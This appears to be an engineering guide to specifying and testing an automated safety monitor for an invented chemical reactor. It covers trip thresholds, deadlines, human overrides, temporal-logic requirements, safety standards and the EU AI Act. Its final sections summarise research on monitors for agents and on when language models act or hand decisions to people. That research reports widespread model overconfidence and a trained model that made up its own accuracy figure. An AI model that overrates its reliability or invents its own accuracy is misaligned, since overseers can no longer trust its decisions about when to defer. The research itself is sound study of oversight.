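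The reactor's monitor could follow the same pattern. If the operator acknowledged the alert, the monitor would stop calling more people but keep the nine-minute deadline. To clear the alarm, the operator would have to enter the reading from the separate flow meter. A second, independent alarm during the investigation would raise *p* far above the action threshold, so the monitor should trip the reactor without waiting.

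Where possible, the monitor should check for the required result instead of a button press. Queensland is gradually installing the European Train Control System, which checks a train's speed and brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time. The equivalent at the reactor is to cancel the countdown when cooling water flows again.

### Silence and lost links

Silence after an alert may mean that the operator is away, is busy with the fault or never received it. The monitor can at least detect a broken link by exchanging a test message with the control room every few seconds.

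If the monitor treats a broken link as a lack of response from operators, it will trip the reactor on every false alarm until the link is fixed. If one control room serves 100 reactors, a day-long outage would cause about 14 spurious trips and cost $7 million. If the monitor does nothing during the outage, it won't act on real hazards, and operators won't be alerted to them. For a single reactor with no interlock, tripping costs $500,000 per alarm and doing nothing costs almost as much, at $490,000. With the interlock working, doing nothing costs only about $10,000 per alarm.

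When the link fails, the reactor's monitor should suspend the countdown rule, sound a local alarm, and leave the trip to the interlock unless a second independent alarm arrives. The plant should also treat the broken link as a fault that needs repair. The International Maritime Organization requires a ship's central panel to show a warning when it loses contact with a connected system, and that system must still be able to sound its own alerts.

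The link from the monitor to the equipment can fail too, so the monitor should check the valve position and temperature to confirm that a trip has worked, and report immediately if it has not.

### Overriding the monitor and restarting the plant

The operator on duty should be able to veto an action at any time before it happens, because that person may have information the monitor lacks, such as that a technician is testing the pump. The veto should cover only that event. A supervisor should decide whether to switch the monitor off for longer, and should give a reason and set a time for it to come back on. On ships, only the master can change the watch alarm's mode or lengthen its quiet period.

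A person and a monitor can also work against each other. Suppose the monitor cuts the feed by 10 per cent every two minutes while the operator, who thinks the alarm is false, keeps raising the feed. Neither can then determine why the temperature is changing. A simple rule is that any command towards the safe state takes priority, whether it comes from the operator or the monitor. If the operator takes over the feed, the monitor stops adjusting it and only alerts, but it can still trip at the deadline unless the operator clears the alarm. The control screen has to show whether the operator or the monitor controls each valve.

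The operator also needs a legitimate way to disagree, but should not be able to defeat the protection. Rail Technology Magazine's *Wootton Bassett SPAD occurred after driver bypassed brake demand* (2016) reports on a steam train in England whose warning system triggered a brake demand in March 2015. The rules required the driver to stop, but the driver instead had the fireman open a valve that bypassed the brake demand, and the train later passed a signal at danger.

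Handing control back needs as much care as taking it. UNECE requires an automated car to switch off films and other distractions on its screens when it prompts the driver to take over. The reactor's monitor should keep the feed at its current setting during the transfer and report that setting to the operator. Frequent transfers also create extra work, because a person taking over has to work out the plant's state again each time. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, raising the penalty for each handover made whichever side was in control, human or AI, keep control for longer. Their model can also keep a person in control after a cluster of errors, even once the work looks normal again. The model doesn't cover emergencies, which may need an immediate override, so the plant should have a stop button that works regardless of who is in control.

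Whoever restarts the plant after a trip should first speak to somebody who has seen the evidence. In August 2006, an automatic system stopped a freight train that had passed a red signal at Purley, south of London. According to RAIB (2007), Britain's rail accident investigators, the driver immediately reset the equipment and drove on without speaking to the signaller. A driver might do this after mistaking a genuine stop for a fault in the warning system, which *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, by McLeod, Walker and Mills, lists as a risk. The reactor's monitor should therefore display the reason for a trip until a second person has agreed to the restart.

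### How the designs fail and what the logs show

People who answer the same alert many times begin to answer it without thinking. McLeod and colleagues surveyed 277 British train drivers, and 56 per cent said they had ever cancelled a warning automatically. In a small sample of train recordings, on seven of 11 occasions drivers were pressing the cancel button before the horn sounded. On the other four, they took an average of 0.60 seconds to respond. Drivers can see the signal and the track magnet in advance, so a quick response does not prove inattention. But when a train passed a red signal near Didcot, one probable reason was that the driver had cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal (RAIB, 2008).

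At the reactor, nobody can read the flow meter in less than ten seconds, so the plant should investigate alarms that operators clear faster than that. The log will not show every problem, however. In ATSB's *Alteration of train automated warning systems*, a confidential reporter claims that drivers regularly muffle the warning buzzers with stickers. If so, the recorder would show a normal alert even though the driver could barely hear it.

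Habitual vetoes are harder to find because nearly all vetoes are correct. An operator who checks carefully and one who always presses "clear" will leave almost identical veto records until the pump fails. Drills with realistic failures can tell the two apart, as can a record of whether the operator opened the flow reading before pressing "clear".

Deadlines don't work if people can extend them freely. At the reactor, a single three-minute extension would move the monitor's trip from 11 minutes to 14, which is too late. The log should record who extended each deadline, by how much and why, and the software should block any extension past 13 minutes. Similarly, holding down the reset button on a ship's watch alarm does not prolong the quiet period. People often want longer deadlines because there are too many false alarms. Rietz describes building owners who distrusted their fire alarms and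 wanted to delay them, and sensibly advises repairing the system instead.

Finally, people may stop responding because they expect the monitor to act. The complacency experiments make this plausible, although they did not test a monitor with a deadline. Signs of it would be increasingly late responses and more events that end in an automatic trip. If *u* rose from 5 to 20 per cent, alert-then-act would cost about $130,000 per alarm, compared with $79,000 for alerting alone. The monitor would also trip the reactor before anyone had started the standby pump, the operator's cheapest remedy, which could have saved the batch.

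## Writing the specification

A specification turns the choices about thresholds, actions and deadlines into requirements that a tester can mark as met or broken. Engineers should write it before anyone connects the monitor to the equipment, because afterwards it is tempting to describe what the monitor already does.

### What the specification has to state

The left column lists what any monitor's specification needs, and the right column fills in each item for the invented reactor. The thresholds come from the calculation that leaves out the interlock and the relief valve, so the company would have to recalculate them if it relied on either.

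| Item | Requirement for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Loss of cooling during a batch, which can burst the vessel 20 minutes later. |
| Safe state | The feed has stopped and emergency water is flowing. |
| Inputs and valid range | Vessel temperature (0 to 150°C), jacket outlet temperature (0 to 100°C) and cooling-valve position (0 to 100 per cent), none more than ten seconds old. |
| Thresholds | The monitor alerts the operator when the probability of a cooling loss is at least 0.5 per cent, and trips the reactor when it is at least 8.7 per cent. |
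| Permitted actions | The monitor may alert, trip, start the standby pump once per event, and cut the feed in steps of 10 per cent, two minutes apart, to no less than half. It never restarts the reactor and never blocks or resets the interlock. |
| Deadline | The monitor trips the reactor nine minutes after an alert, or at 102°C if that comes sooner, unless the operator has cleared the alarm or cooling has returned. |
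| Missed trips | When the operator does not stop a real cooling loss, the monitor fails to trip in time no more than 1 time in 10. |
| Spurious trips | The monitor causes no more than three a year. |
| Sensor or model failure | If a reading is missing, old or out of range, or the model takes more than ten seconds to answer, the monitor tells the operator and stops acting. It can still send alerts. |
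| Lost link | If the monitor loses contact with the control room, it sounds a local alarm within ten seconds and suspends the countdown. It may still trip at 8.7 per cent. |
| Log | The monitor records every reading, probability, alert, reply, action and changed deadline, with the time and the software version. |

The limit on spurious trips follows from earlier figures. The monitor gives about 50 false alarms a year. If 5 per cent of them go unanswered, the countdown causes 2.5 spurious trips a year, and a second independent alarm that is false at the same time adds one every two years. Three spurious trips a year cost $1.5 million, but a monitor that detects 90 per cent of cooling losses saves about $2.2 million a year by tripping the reactor when the operator fails to. With a working interlock, that saving would be about a hundred times smaller, so three spurious trips a year would be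 far too many.

Both limits need a definition of what counts toward them. A trip is spurious if an inspection afterwards finds that the cooling was working. Without that definition, the supplier and the plant could argue over whether each trip was spurious.

### Why "act only when necessary" cannot be tested

The sentence "the monitor shall act only when necessary" would be a poor replacement for half of this table, because a trip prevents the event that would have shown whether it was necessary. Once the feed has stopped, nobody can find out whether the operator would have started the standby pump a minute later. An inspector can establish that the main pump had failed, which proves that the hazard was real but not that the trip was needed. Two testers could therefore read the same log and reach opposite verdicts. A designer also couldn't use the sentence to choose between a threshold of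 5 per cent and one of 50.

The reactor's specification replaces the sentence with a rule for each trip (none below 8.7 per cent before the deadline) and a limit of three spurious trips a year. A tester can use the log to check the rule and inspection reports to check the limit. The rule doesn't cover everything the sentence did, since a trip at 9 per cent complies with it even if the alarm turns out to be false. ISO/IEC warns that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as the safety function depends on the specification.

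### Requirements in temporal logic

Plain sentences can still be ambiguous. "Trip nine minutes after an alert" leaves open whether a trip at nine minutes and 20 seconds complies. Temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, is a notation for statements about what must happen and when. Later versions added time limits. The reactor's requirements use these symbols:

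| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Always: what follows holds at every moment |
| F<sub>[0,5]</sub> | At some moment in the next five seconds |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | And, or, not |
| *p* | The latest probability of a cooling loss, which the monitor updates once a minute |
| *D* | An alert is open and its deadline (nine minutes or 102°C) has arrived |
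| *L* | The monitor has lost contact with the control room |
| *T* | The monitor sends the trip command |
| *S* | The local alarm is sounding |

The three formulas below apply while the inputs are valid, from the start of a batch until the reactor trips or the batch ends.

| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Trip when due | G((*p* ≥ 0.087 ∨ (*D* ∧ ¬*L*)) → F<sub>[0,5]</sub> *T*) | Whenever the probability reaches 8.7 per cent, or a deadline arrives while the link works, the monitor trips the reactor within five seconds. |
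| Do not trip early | G((*p* < 0.087 ∧ ¬*D*) → ¬*T*) | While the probability is below 8.7 per cent and no deadline has arrived, the monitor does not trip the reactor. |
| Lost link | G(*L* → F<sub>[0,10]</sub> *S*) ∧ G((*L* ∧ *p* < 0.087) → ¬*T*) | Whenever the link is down, the local alarm sounds within ten seconds, and the monitor does not trip the reactor below 8.7 per cent. |

"Do not trip early" is not enough by itself, because a monitor that never tripped would satisfy it.

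A program can check these formulas against a log, second by second. If the monitor sends an alert at 14:02:00 and nobody responds, the deadline is 14:11:00. A trip at 14:11:04 passes, but one at 14:11:07 fails. The program doesn't check whether *p* is accurate, so a monitor whose probabilities are badly wrong can pass every check.

### Settling conflicts with a list of priorities

The formulas contain a conflict that is easy to miss in the plain sentences. Suppose a deadline arrives while the link is working, and the link fails two seconds later, before the monitor has sent the trip command. "Trip when due" still requires a trip within the remaining three seconds, but "lost link" forbids it. Engineers can use software to search for such cases and write an exception for each, but they may not find them all. An ordered list of priorities also covers the cases nobody foresaw, because the monitor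 always follows whichever requirement ranks higher.

The best-known example comes from the US Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has blacked out, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its developers ranked three requirements:

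1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede.
3. Avoid collision.

Preventing crashes is the system's whole purpose, but it ranks last among the requirements. "Do no harm" means that the system must not make the aircraft less safe than it would be without it, so it should not pull up based on unreliable position data, even if those data show a mountain ahead. "Do not impede" means that it must not interfere with flying that the pilot intends. Pulling up early to leave a comfortable margin would ruin a pilot's diving attack on a target, so the system waits until almost the last moment at which a recovery still works. With this order of priorities, the system will fail to prevent some crashes, but pilots have less reason to switch it off, which would keep it from preventing any.

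The reactor's specification can use the same method, but the priorities should be in a different order. A needless pull-up can endanger an aircraft flying close to others, while a needless trip puts the reactor in its safe state and costs $500,000. A sensible order is first to avoid interfering with the other safeguards, second to trip the reactor when a trip is due, and third to protect the batch and the operator's time to respond. In the example of the failing link, the monitor should therefore trip the reactor. The operator has already had the full nine minutes with a working link, so the reason for suspending the countdown does not apply.

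When requirements are ranked in a strict order, no amount of benefit lower down can outweigh even a small breach higher up, so the top requirement has to be narrow. Taken literally, "do no harm" would forbid every trip, because every trip leads to a restart and restarts are dangerous. For the reactor, the top requirement should forbid only commands that restart the reactor or that block or reset the interlock.

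### Specifying a learned model

A fixed temperature trip should activate above 105°C and do nothing below, so an engineer can specify its correct output for every input. Nobody can do this for the monitor's model. If its input is two minutes of readings from three sensors, taken every ten seconds, it receives 36 numbers. With a thousand possible values for each number, there are 10<sup>108</sup> combinations, and an engineer who knew the correct output for all of them would not need a learned model.

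The specification can still state the conditions under which the model may act. Outside those conditions, the monitor should only alert people. For the reactor, the conditions would include the recipes, feed rates and cooling-water temperatures in the training data. Checking each sensor's range separately is not enough, because every reading can be normal while the combination is new. ISO/IEC lists seasonal changes, unforeseen inputs from operators and new sensors among the causes of drift. For example, training data collected between April and September may not include the colder water that fills the reactor's jacket in winter.

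The specification can also limit error rates, provided that it defines which cases each limit covers. A model could miss only 5 per cent of cooling losses overall but 40 per cent of those in one rarely used recipe, so the limit should apply to each recipe. The reactor also needs a limit on calibration error, because its thresholds are probabilities. For example, if the model gives a set of periods a 5 to 15 per cent probability of cooling loss, cooling should be lost in 5 to 15 per cent of them.

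The strongest guarantees are about the software and equipment around the model. If the program that passes on the monitor's commands has no restart command, an engineer can prove that the monitor never sends one, whatever the model calculates. The ban on tripping early is just as easy to enforce, given *p*. But this kind of check can only stop the monitor from acting. If the model overlooks a cooling loss, there is no command to check, so the plant needs an independent interlock for that case.

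### What the functional-safety standards require

IEC 61511 applies the general standard, IEC 61508, to the process industries, including chemical plants. Once a company relies on a function to reduce risk, the standards govern how reliable that function must be and how engineers develop and maintain it. They don't determine whether a person or a machine should respond to a given hazard, or how probable the hazard must be before either one responds.

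Safety standards affect the choice indirectly. IEC 61511 lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a control system not built as a safety system. The reactor's limit of 1 missed trip in 10 is within that allowance. A limit of 1 in 50 would be a SIL 1 requirement, and the company would have to develop the learned model to a standard written for conventional software.

The technical report from ISO/IEC offers a way to classify such cases, although as Nemko, a certification company, points out, it gives guidance and imposes no requirements. It combines how a plant uses AI with how well engineers can assure the technology. The levels of use that matter most for monitors are:

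| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | The plant relies on the monitor to trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | The monitor diagnoses faults in the trip's thermometers |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The monitor's early alerts mean that the interlock has to trip less often |
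| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | The monitor only reads data and writes maintenance reports |

Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing a safety system. The technology is in Class I if existing safety standards are enough to assure it, and in Class II if they are enough with additional methods. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no sufficient methods in 2024. Simple linear models can be in Class I, while deep neural networks are more likely to be in Class II or III. Class III technology has no recognised route to approval at levels A to C. At those levels, models may learn only during development, so the reactor's model must stay fixed once in service.

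The classification conflicts with the cost calculation. A monitor's authority to trip is most valuable where no reliable interlock backs it up, but there the plant depends on the monitor. That puts the monitor at level A1, where the technology is hardest to approve. If a simple measurement can detect a hazard in time, a conventional interlock is clearly the better choice. The choice is harder for hazards that only a learned model can detect early enough.

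The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. The first part covers requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it as a project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance, and ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for it covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors. The third part contains the worked examples that were still in draft in April 2026.

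### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places its main safety duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. A monitor can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as pressure equipment, and the law requires an outside assessment of that product. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating.

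In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified the definition and postponed the duties. A safety component is now one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers people or property. A system that only optimises performance or adds convenience does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, difficulties with technical standards helped to drive the delay. The current dates are:

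| Use of the monitor | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | 2 August 2028, through equivalent rules in machinery law |

A monitor already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same type and model. The recital that explains this rule does not mention retraining, so a company that updates its AI model every year cannot be sure how long the exemption lasts. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

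The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example very close to the reactor's monitor, a system that predicts runaway pressure in pressure equipment and triggers a shutdown. They class this system as a safety component and count false positives, false negatives, drift and late outputs as failures. But purely financial loss does not count as endangering anyone, so a missed trip at the reactor would matter under the Act, but not a spurious trip that only delayed production.

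In critical infrastructure, the Act's duties may apply to a system that acts but not to one that only alerts people. In draft examples, the European Commission treats a system that controls fire alarms in a data centre as high-risk, but not one that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage. The warning system is one precaution among several, the operator decides what to do, and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. The law firm Cuatrecasas also reads the draft as excluding functions that only inform.

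The examples do not draw this line consistently. A system described only as recognising heavy objects on weak bridges is a safety component, but a robot that patrols a heating plant and can only detect problems is not. For regulated products, the draft guidelines list monitoring and detection among the safety functions. Limiting a monitor to alerts might therefore take it out of the high-risk class on a power grid but probably not on a pressure vessel. A company that can avoid the high-risk class this way has a legal incentive to choose alerts, even if its operators rarely respond in time.

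### What human oversight means under the Act

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

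The article requires a person to confirm an action beforehand only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A monitor that trips the reactor by itself can therefore comply. The CISA guidance on industrial AI advises more caution about control without a person, but it isn't binding.

The article leaves the hardest choices to the designer. It sets no action threshold, response time or limit on spurious trips, and it does not specify whether an operator's silence counts as approval or refusal. Sector rules sometimes settle some of these choices, as US pipeline rules do by setting a time limit for closing valves after a rupture. The requirement for a stop button also needs interpretation. Switching off the reactor's monitor during a cooling failure stops the software but leaves the vessel heating up, so the button should also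 trip the reactor.

An override can also make things worse. ISO/IEC gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why an automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over. The reactor's operator could make the same mistake by clearing a correct alarm, so the monitor requires a flow reading first. This requirement is compatible with the Act's right to override as long as the operator can meet it in the time available.

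### Who answers for a wrong trip or a missed one

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A plant that buys a monitor sold for maintenance planning and wires it to the trip changes the monitor's intended purpose. That change may make the monitor high-risk and turn the plant from deployer into provider without its operators noticing.

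Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must then provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. The plant would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them, so it should check for such a clause before buying.

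Liability law and contracts, rather than these duties, determine who pays for an accident. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and makes manufacturers liable for injuries and some property damage from defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover damage to property used only for business, so a plant that loses a batch to a spurious trip would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

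A company can use the specification to assign responsibility in advance. Dai and colleagues would widen a system's autonomy only when each condition for safe operation has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named owner for escalation. At the reactor, the manager who approved the 8.7 per cent threshold would answer for a false trip at 9 per cent, because the monitor did what the specification required. If someone had extended the deadline past 13 minutes, the log would record who did it and who allowed the software to accept the change. Blaming the operator is fair only if the operator had the time and information to decide differently.

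The supplier should answer for a monitor that breaks its error limits, but the plant may find it very hard to prove that a monitor misses too many trips. Cooling fails about once every two years, so ten failures take 20 years. Even a monitor that met its limit of missing 1 in 10 would miss three or more of those ten 7 per cent of the time, so three misses would still be weak evidence. The company therefore needs evidence about missed trips before the monitor goes into service. Evidence about spurious trips comes much faster. A monitor that averages three a year would cause seven or more in only about 3 per cent of years, so seven in the first year would be good grounds for a claim.

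## Testing whether the monitor acts and alerts at the right times

The reactor's specification allows the monitor to miss 1 real cooling loss in 10 and to cause three spurious trips a year. Cooling fails only about once every two years, so the plant can't connect the monitor and wait to see whether it meets those limits. Most of the evidence has to come from tests without a real hazard, and each kind of test leaves out something that matters in real operation.

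### The order of the tests

Engineers usually start with tests that are cheap and harmless and move towards the real plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to controllers that learn by trial and error, recommends recorded scenarios first, then simulation, shadow mode and a limited trial. Full use comes only after engineers have tested the means of going back to the old system. CISA gives similar advice for industrial plants. For the reactor, the order would be:

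| Test | How it works | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The monitor reads the logs of past batches | False alarms under real sensor noise | What an action would have changed, because a log does not respond |
| Simulation | Software imitates the reactor and its failures | Whether actions work, over thousands of failures | Anything the simulation leaves out |
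| Hardware in the loop | Engineers connect the monitor's real computer and trip relay to a simulated reactor | Delays, wiring mistakes and lost commands | How the real vessel and valves behave |
| Injected faults | Engineers freeze a sensor, cut a cable or jam a valve on purpose | Whether the monitor stops acting when it should | Faults nobody thought of |
| Shadow mode | The monitor reads live data, but software only records its actions | Spurious trips in normal service | How operators and equipment respond |
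| Staged authority | The monitor receives its permitted actions a few at a time | The effects of mild actions on people and plant | Whether a rarely used action will work |
| Checks in service | Engineers track errors and replay known failures | Whether the monitor has changed | Whether it would detect a new kind of failure |

A monitor can perform better on recorded data than it would in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends keeping the test data away from the people who train the model and having independent testers verify it. Even then, the recordings may contain an accidental clue to the outcome. In the robot experiments of *RESCUE*, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. If the reactor's recordings of cooling losses all end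 in a shutdown, a model could score well by detecting the shutdown instead of the cooling loss. The testers should therefore cut each recording off before the first alarm.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests run no faster than the real process. At twenty minutes each, 300 simulated cooling losses take 100 hours and 3,000 take about six weeks. It therefore makes sense to use pure simulation for large numbers of tests and hardware for faults that software does not reproduce, such as a sticking relay. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not matter.

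The most informative faults to inject are those that simple checks miss. A thermometer stuck at 80°C still sends a new, in-range reading every ten seconds. If the tester freezes the reading and stops the cooling pump at the same time, the monitor has to detect the failure from the valve position and the outlet water alone.

Shadow mode provides real sensor data without the risk, but nobody hears the alerts, so it gives no information about how operators respond. A limited trial also leaves some behavior untested. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a learned controller drove a real car. Software limited the car to 15 km/h in the first tests, although the controller could command 35 km/h. The limit made mistakes less dangerous, but a good result at 15 km/h is weak evidence about driving at 35. Similarly, fifty correct cuts to a reactor's feed do not show that the monitor can trip the reactor correctly.

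### Why accurate detection is not enough

A monitor that detects most failures can still do more harm than good if its alarms come too late or interrupt work that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect prediction of failures would improve the success rate of language-model agents by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Correcting an agent mid-task sometimes causes a run to fail that would have succeeded.

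In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's attempts at simulated household tasks up to a chosen moment, then tried each available action from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70 per cent, handing over was best in 46 per cent of cases and quitting was best in 48 per cent. A monitor could not distinguish these cases using the predicted chance of failure alone.

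They then trained the same kind of predictor to estimate the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure. This cut the average shortfall from the best available action from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where completing a task is worth about 1. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of interventions handed over less often than one that reacted to predicted failure (35 versus 48 per cent) and succeeded more often (45 versus 37 per cent). The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning problems, so its size depends on how much an intervention can change the outcome.

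The reactor example has the same problem with timing. A trip three minutes after the pump fails will save the vessel, but by 14 minutes it is too late, and the best response is to evacuate the building. A test that counted alarms at both times as correct detections would give the monitor full credit for an alarm that came too late to prevent the burst. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

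### Comparing an alarm with doing nothing

*RESCUE* applied this idea to simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every few steps, so they could return to any saved moment and continue the task with a different response. They ran 1,562 tasks, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 of these alternative continuations.

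The branches show when a failure can still be corrected. One of the two robot controllers failed in 66 runs under realistic disturbances. Only 14 of those runs contained a moment from which continuing had a good chance of success. With a short scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released its grip if necessary and backed away, the number rose to 33. For a weaker version of the robot, the same recovery made things worse. A tester at the reactor could do the same, branching a simulated cooling loss at every minute and trying a trip, a feed cut and the standby pump from each point. This would give a latest useful time for each action instead of a single deadline for all.

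*RESCUE* also derives the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping a task on every alarm still costs less than never intervening. In simplified notation, it is

*f*\* = [*h* / (1 − *h*)] × *dG* / *K*

Here *h* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures that the monitor detects, *G* is the saving from stopping a failed run early (the cost of one step multiplied by the number of steps saved), and *K* is the cost of stopping a good run, including the new attempt.

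For the controller above, 13.7 per cent of runs failed. The simplest monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, detected 88 per cent of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping at that point saved 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets of the robot, while a false alarm caused a loss equivalent to 1.24 resets. The formula gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1 per cent, where 0.159 is the ratio of failed to successful runs. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, so using it lost more than it saved.

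An ideal detector that identified every failure at the first step would still do worse than never intervening if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the controller and when the false alarms occurred. In the main conditions, none of the real monitors was shown to do better than never intervening. This would not have shown up in the usual measures of accuracy and timing. Across all conditions, those measures favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, while the cost measure favoured them in none of 15. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run at step 168 came closer to breaking even than the progress monitor did.

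Monitors did better where failures were common. With a deliberately weakened robot, one learned monitor did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations, and its largest gain came where 34 per cent of runs failed. Having alarms trigger the scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13, which supports giving a monitor mild actions before drastic ones.

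### From cheap robot failures to costly rare ones

Every failure in *RESCUE* was a simulated task that ran out of time, without damage or injury. That limits how far its numbers apply to a reactor, but the formula can be used with a reactor's costs. Stopping a real cooling loss saves $49.5 million (*G*) and shutting down for a false alarm costs $500,000 (*K*), so *G*/*K* is 99, compared with about 0.18 for the ideal robot detector. Failures are also far rarer in the reactor, occurring in one of every 10,000 monitored periods.

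These differences have opposite effects on the break-even false-alarm rate. Relative to a false alarm, a failure at the reactor costs about 540 times as much as one in the robot tests, but its odds are about 1,600 times lower. With a detection rate of 99 per cent, the reactor's break-even rate is 0.98 per cent, about a third of the break-even rate for the ideal robot detector. The reactor's monitor gives false alarms in 1 per cent of periods, so tripping the reactor on every alarm would be slightly worse than doing nothing, even though an accident would cost $50 million.

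That comparison assumes that nothing else would stop the hazard. If the alternative is alerting an operator who stops 90 per cent of real hazards, tripping is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. If the alternative is leaving the job to a working interlock, the limit is about 0.01 per cent. A plant should therefore compare its monitor with the safeguards it already has, even though "never intervene" was a fair baseline for the robots.

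A monitor can give more false alarms on new data than its threshold was set to allow, and this finding probably applies to plants without adjustment. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to give 5 per cent false alarms on one set of runs, but on new runs the rate was about 7 per cent for the progress monitor and 26.5 per cent for one of the learned monitors. A plant should therefore use the rate measured on new data in the formula, not the rate the supplier aimed for.

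### Testing the probabilities

The reactor's monitor trips at a reported probability of 8.7 per cent, so testers have to check its calibration as well as its alarms. If the reported probabilities are wrong, engineers can recalibrate the monitor by replacing each one with the observed frequency.

Zhang and colleagues recalibrated one confidence score, cutting its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it did not improve. This result applies when the designer can choose the threshold after recalibration, because recalibration keeps cases in the same order and a new threshold can divide them in the same places as before. The reactor's threshold, however, is based on costs and stays at 8.7 per cent. A monitor that reports 9 per cent when the true probability is 2 per cent would trip the plant when it should alert the operator, and recalibration would correct that.

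Live data are enough to check only the low end of the probability scale. After a single alarm the probability of a real hazard is about 1 per cent, so 100 alarms, which take two years to collect, should include one cooling loss. Testers have to use simulated failures for the rest of the scale. If half the periods in the test set contain a cooling loss, a probability that is correct on the test set is far too high for the plant, where the odds of a cooling loss are 1 to 9,999. To correct for this, the tester converts the reported probability to odds and divides them by 9,999. A reported 50 per cent becomes 0.01 per cent, and the monitor has to report 99.9 per cent on the test set before the probability in service reaches 8.7 per cent.

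A correction that works in one place can fail in another. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites a study in which recalibration fitted on one kind of data worsened calibration in about a third of transfers to another kind. The company should repeat the check for each plant and recipe, because an average across them can hide errors that cancel out.

### Whether language models hand over at the right time

If the monitor is a language-model agent, plant staff also need to know when it will act on its own judgement and when it will ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models from four families on decisions taken from human records, including whether a hotel guest would cancel, a lender would approve a loan or readers would find a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or passed the decision to a person. The prompt also gave the accuracy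 of a simple rule for the case, so the researchers could vary how confident the model should be.

Each model's threshold was the estimated accuracy at which it would hand over half the time. If a wrong action is *R* times as bad as handing over, the right threshold is 1 − 1/*R*, or 75 per cent when *R* is 4. The models' thresholds ranged from 53 per cent to over 100. A threshold above 100 means that the model would usually hand over even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, and two models from the same company differed by 38 percentage points.

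The models were overconfident in 201 (66 per cent) of 304 combinations of model and condition. One of them, GPT-5-mini, looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent and a true accuracy of 78 per cent. But in individual conditions, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, and allowed them more reasoning before they answered. The share of correct choices between acting and asking was:

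| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training was more effective still. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt and used it to calculate the expected cost. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training. But when they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, its score fell to about 84 per cent, and to between 48 and 68 per cent when *R* was 4. It still did the arithmetic correctly but used an accuracy it had made up, so it had learned the cost rule without learning to judge its own reliability.

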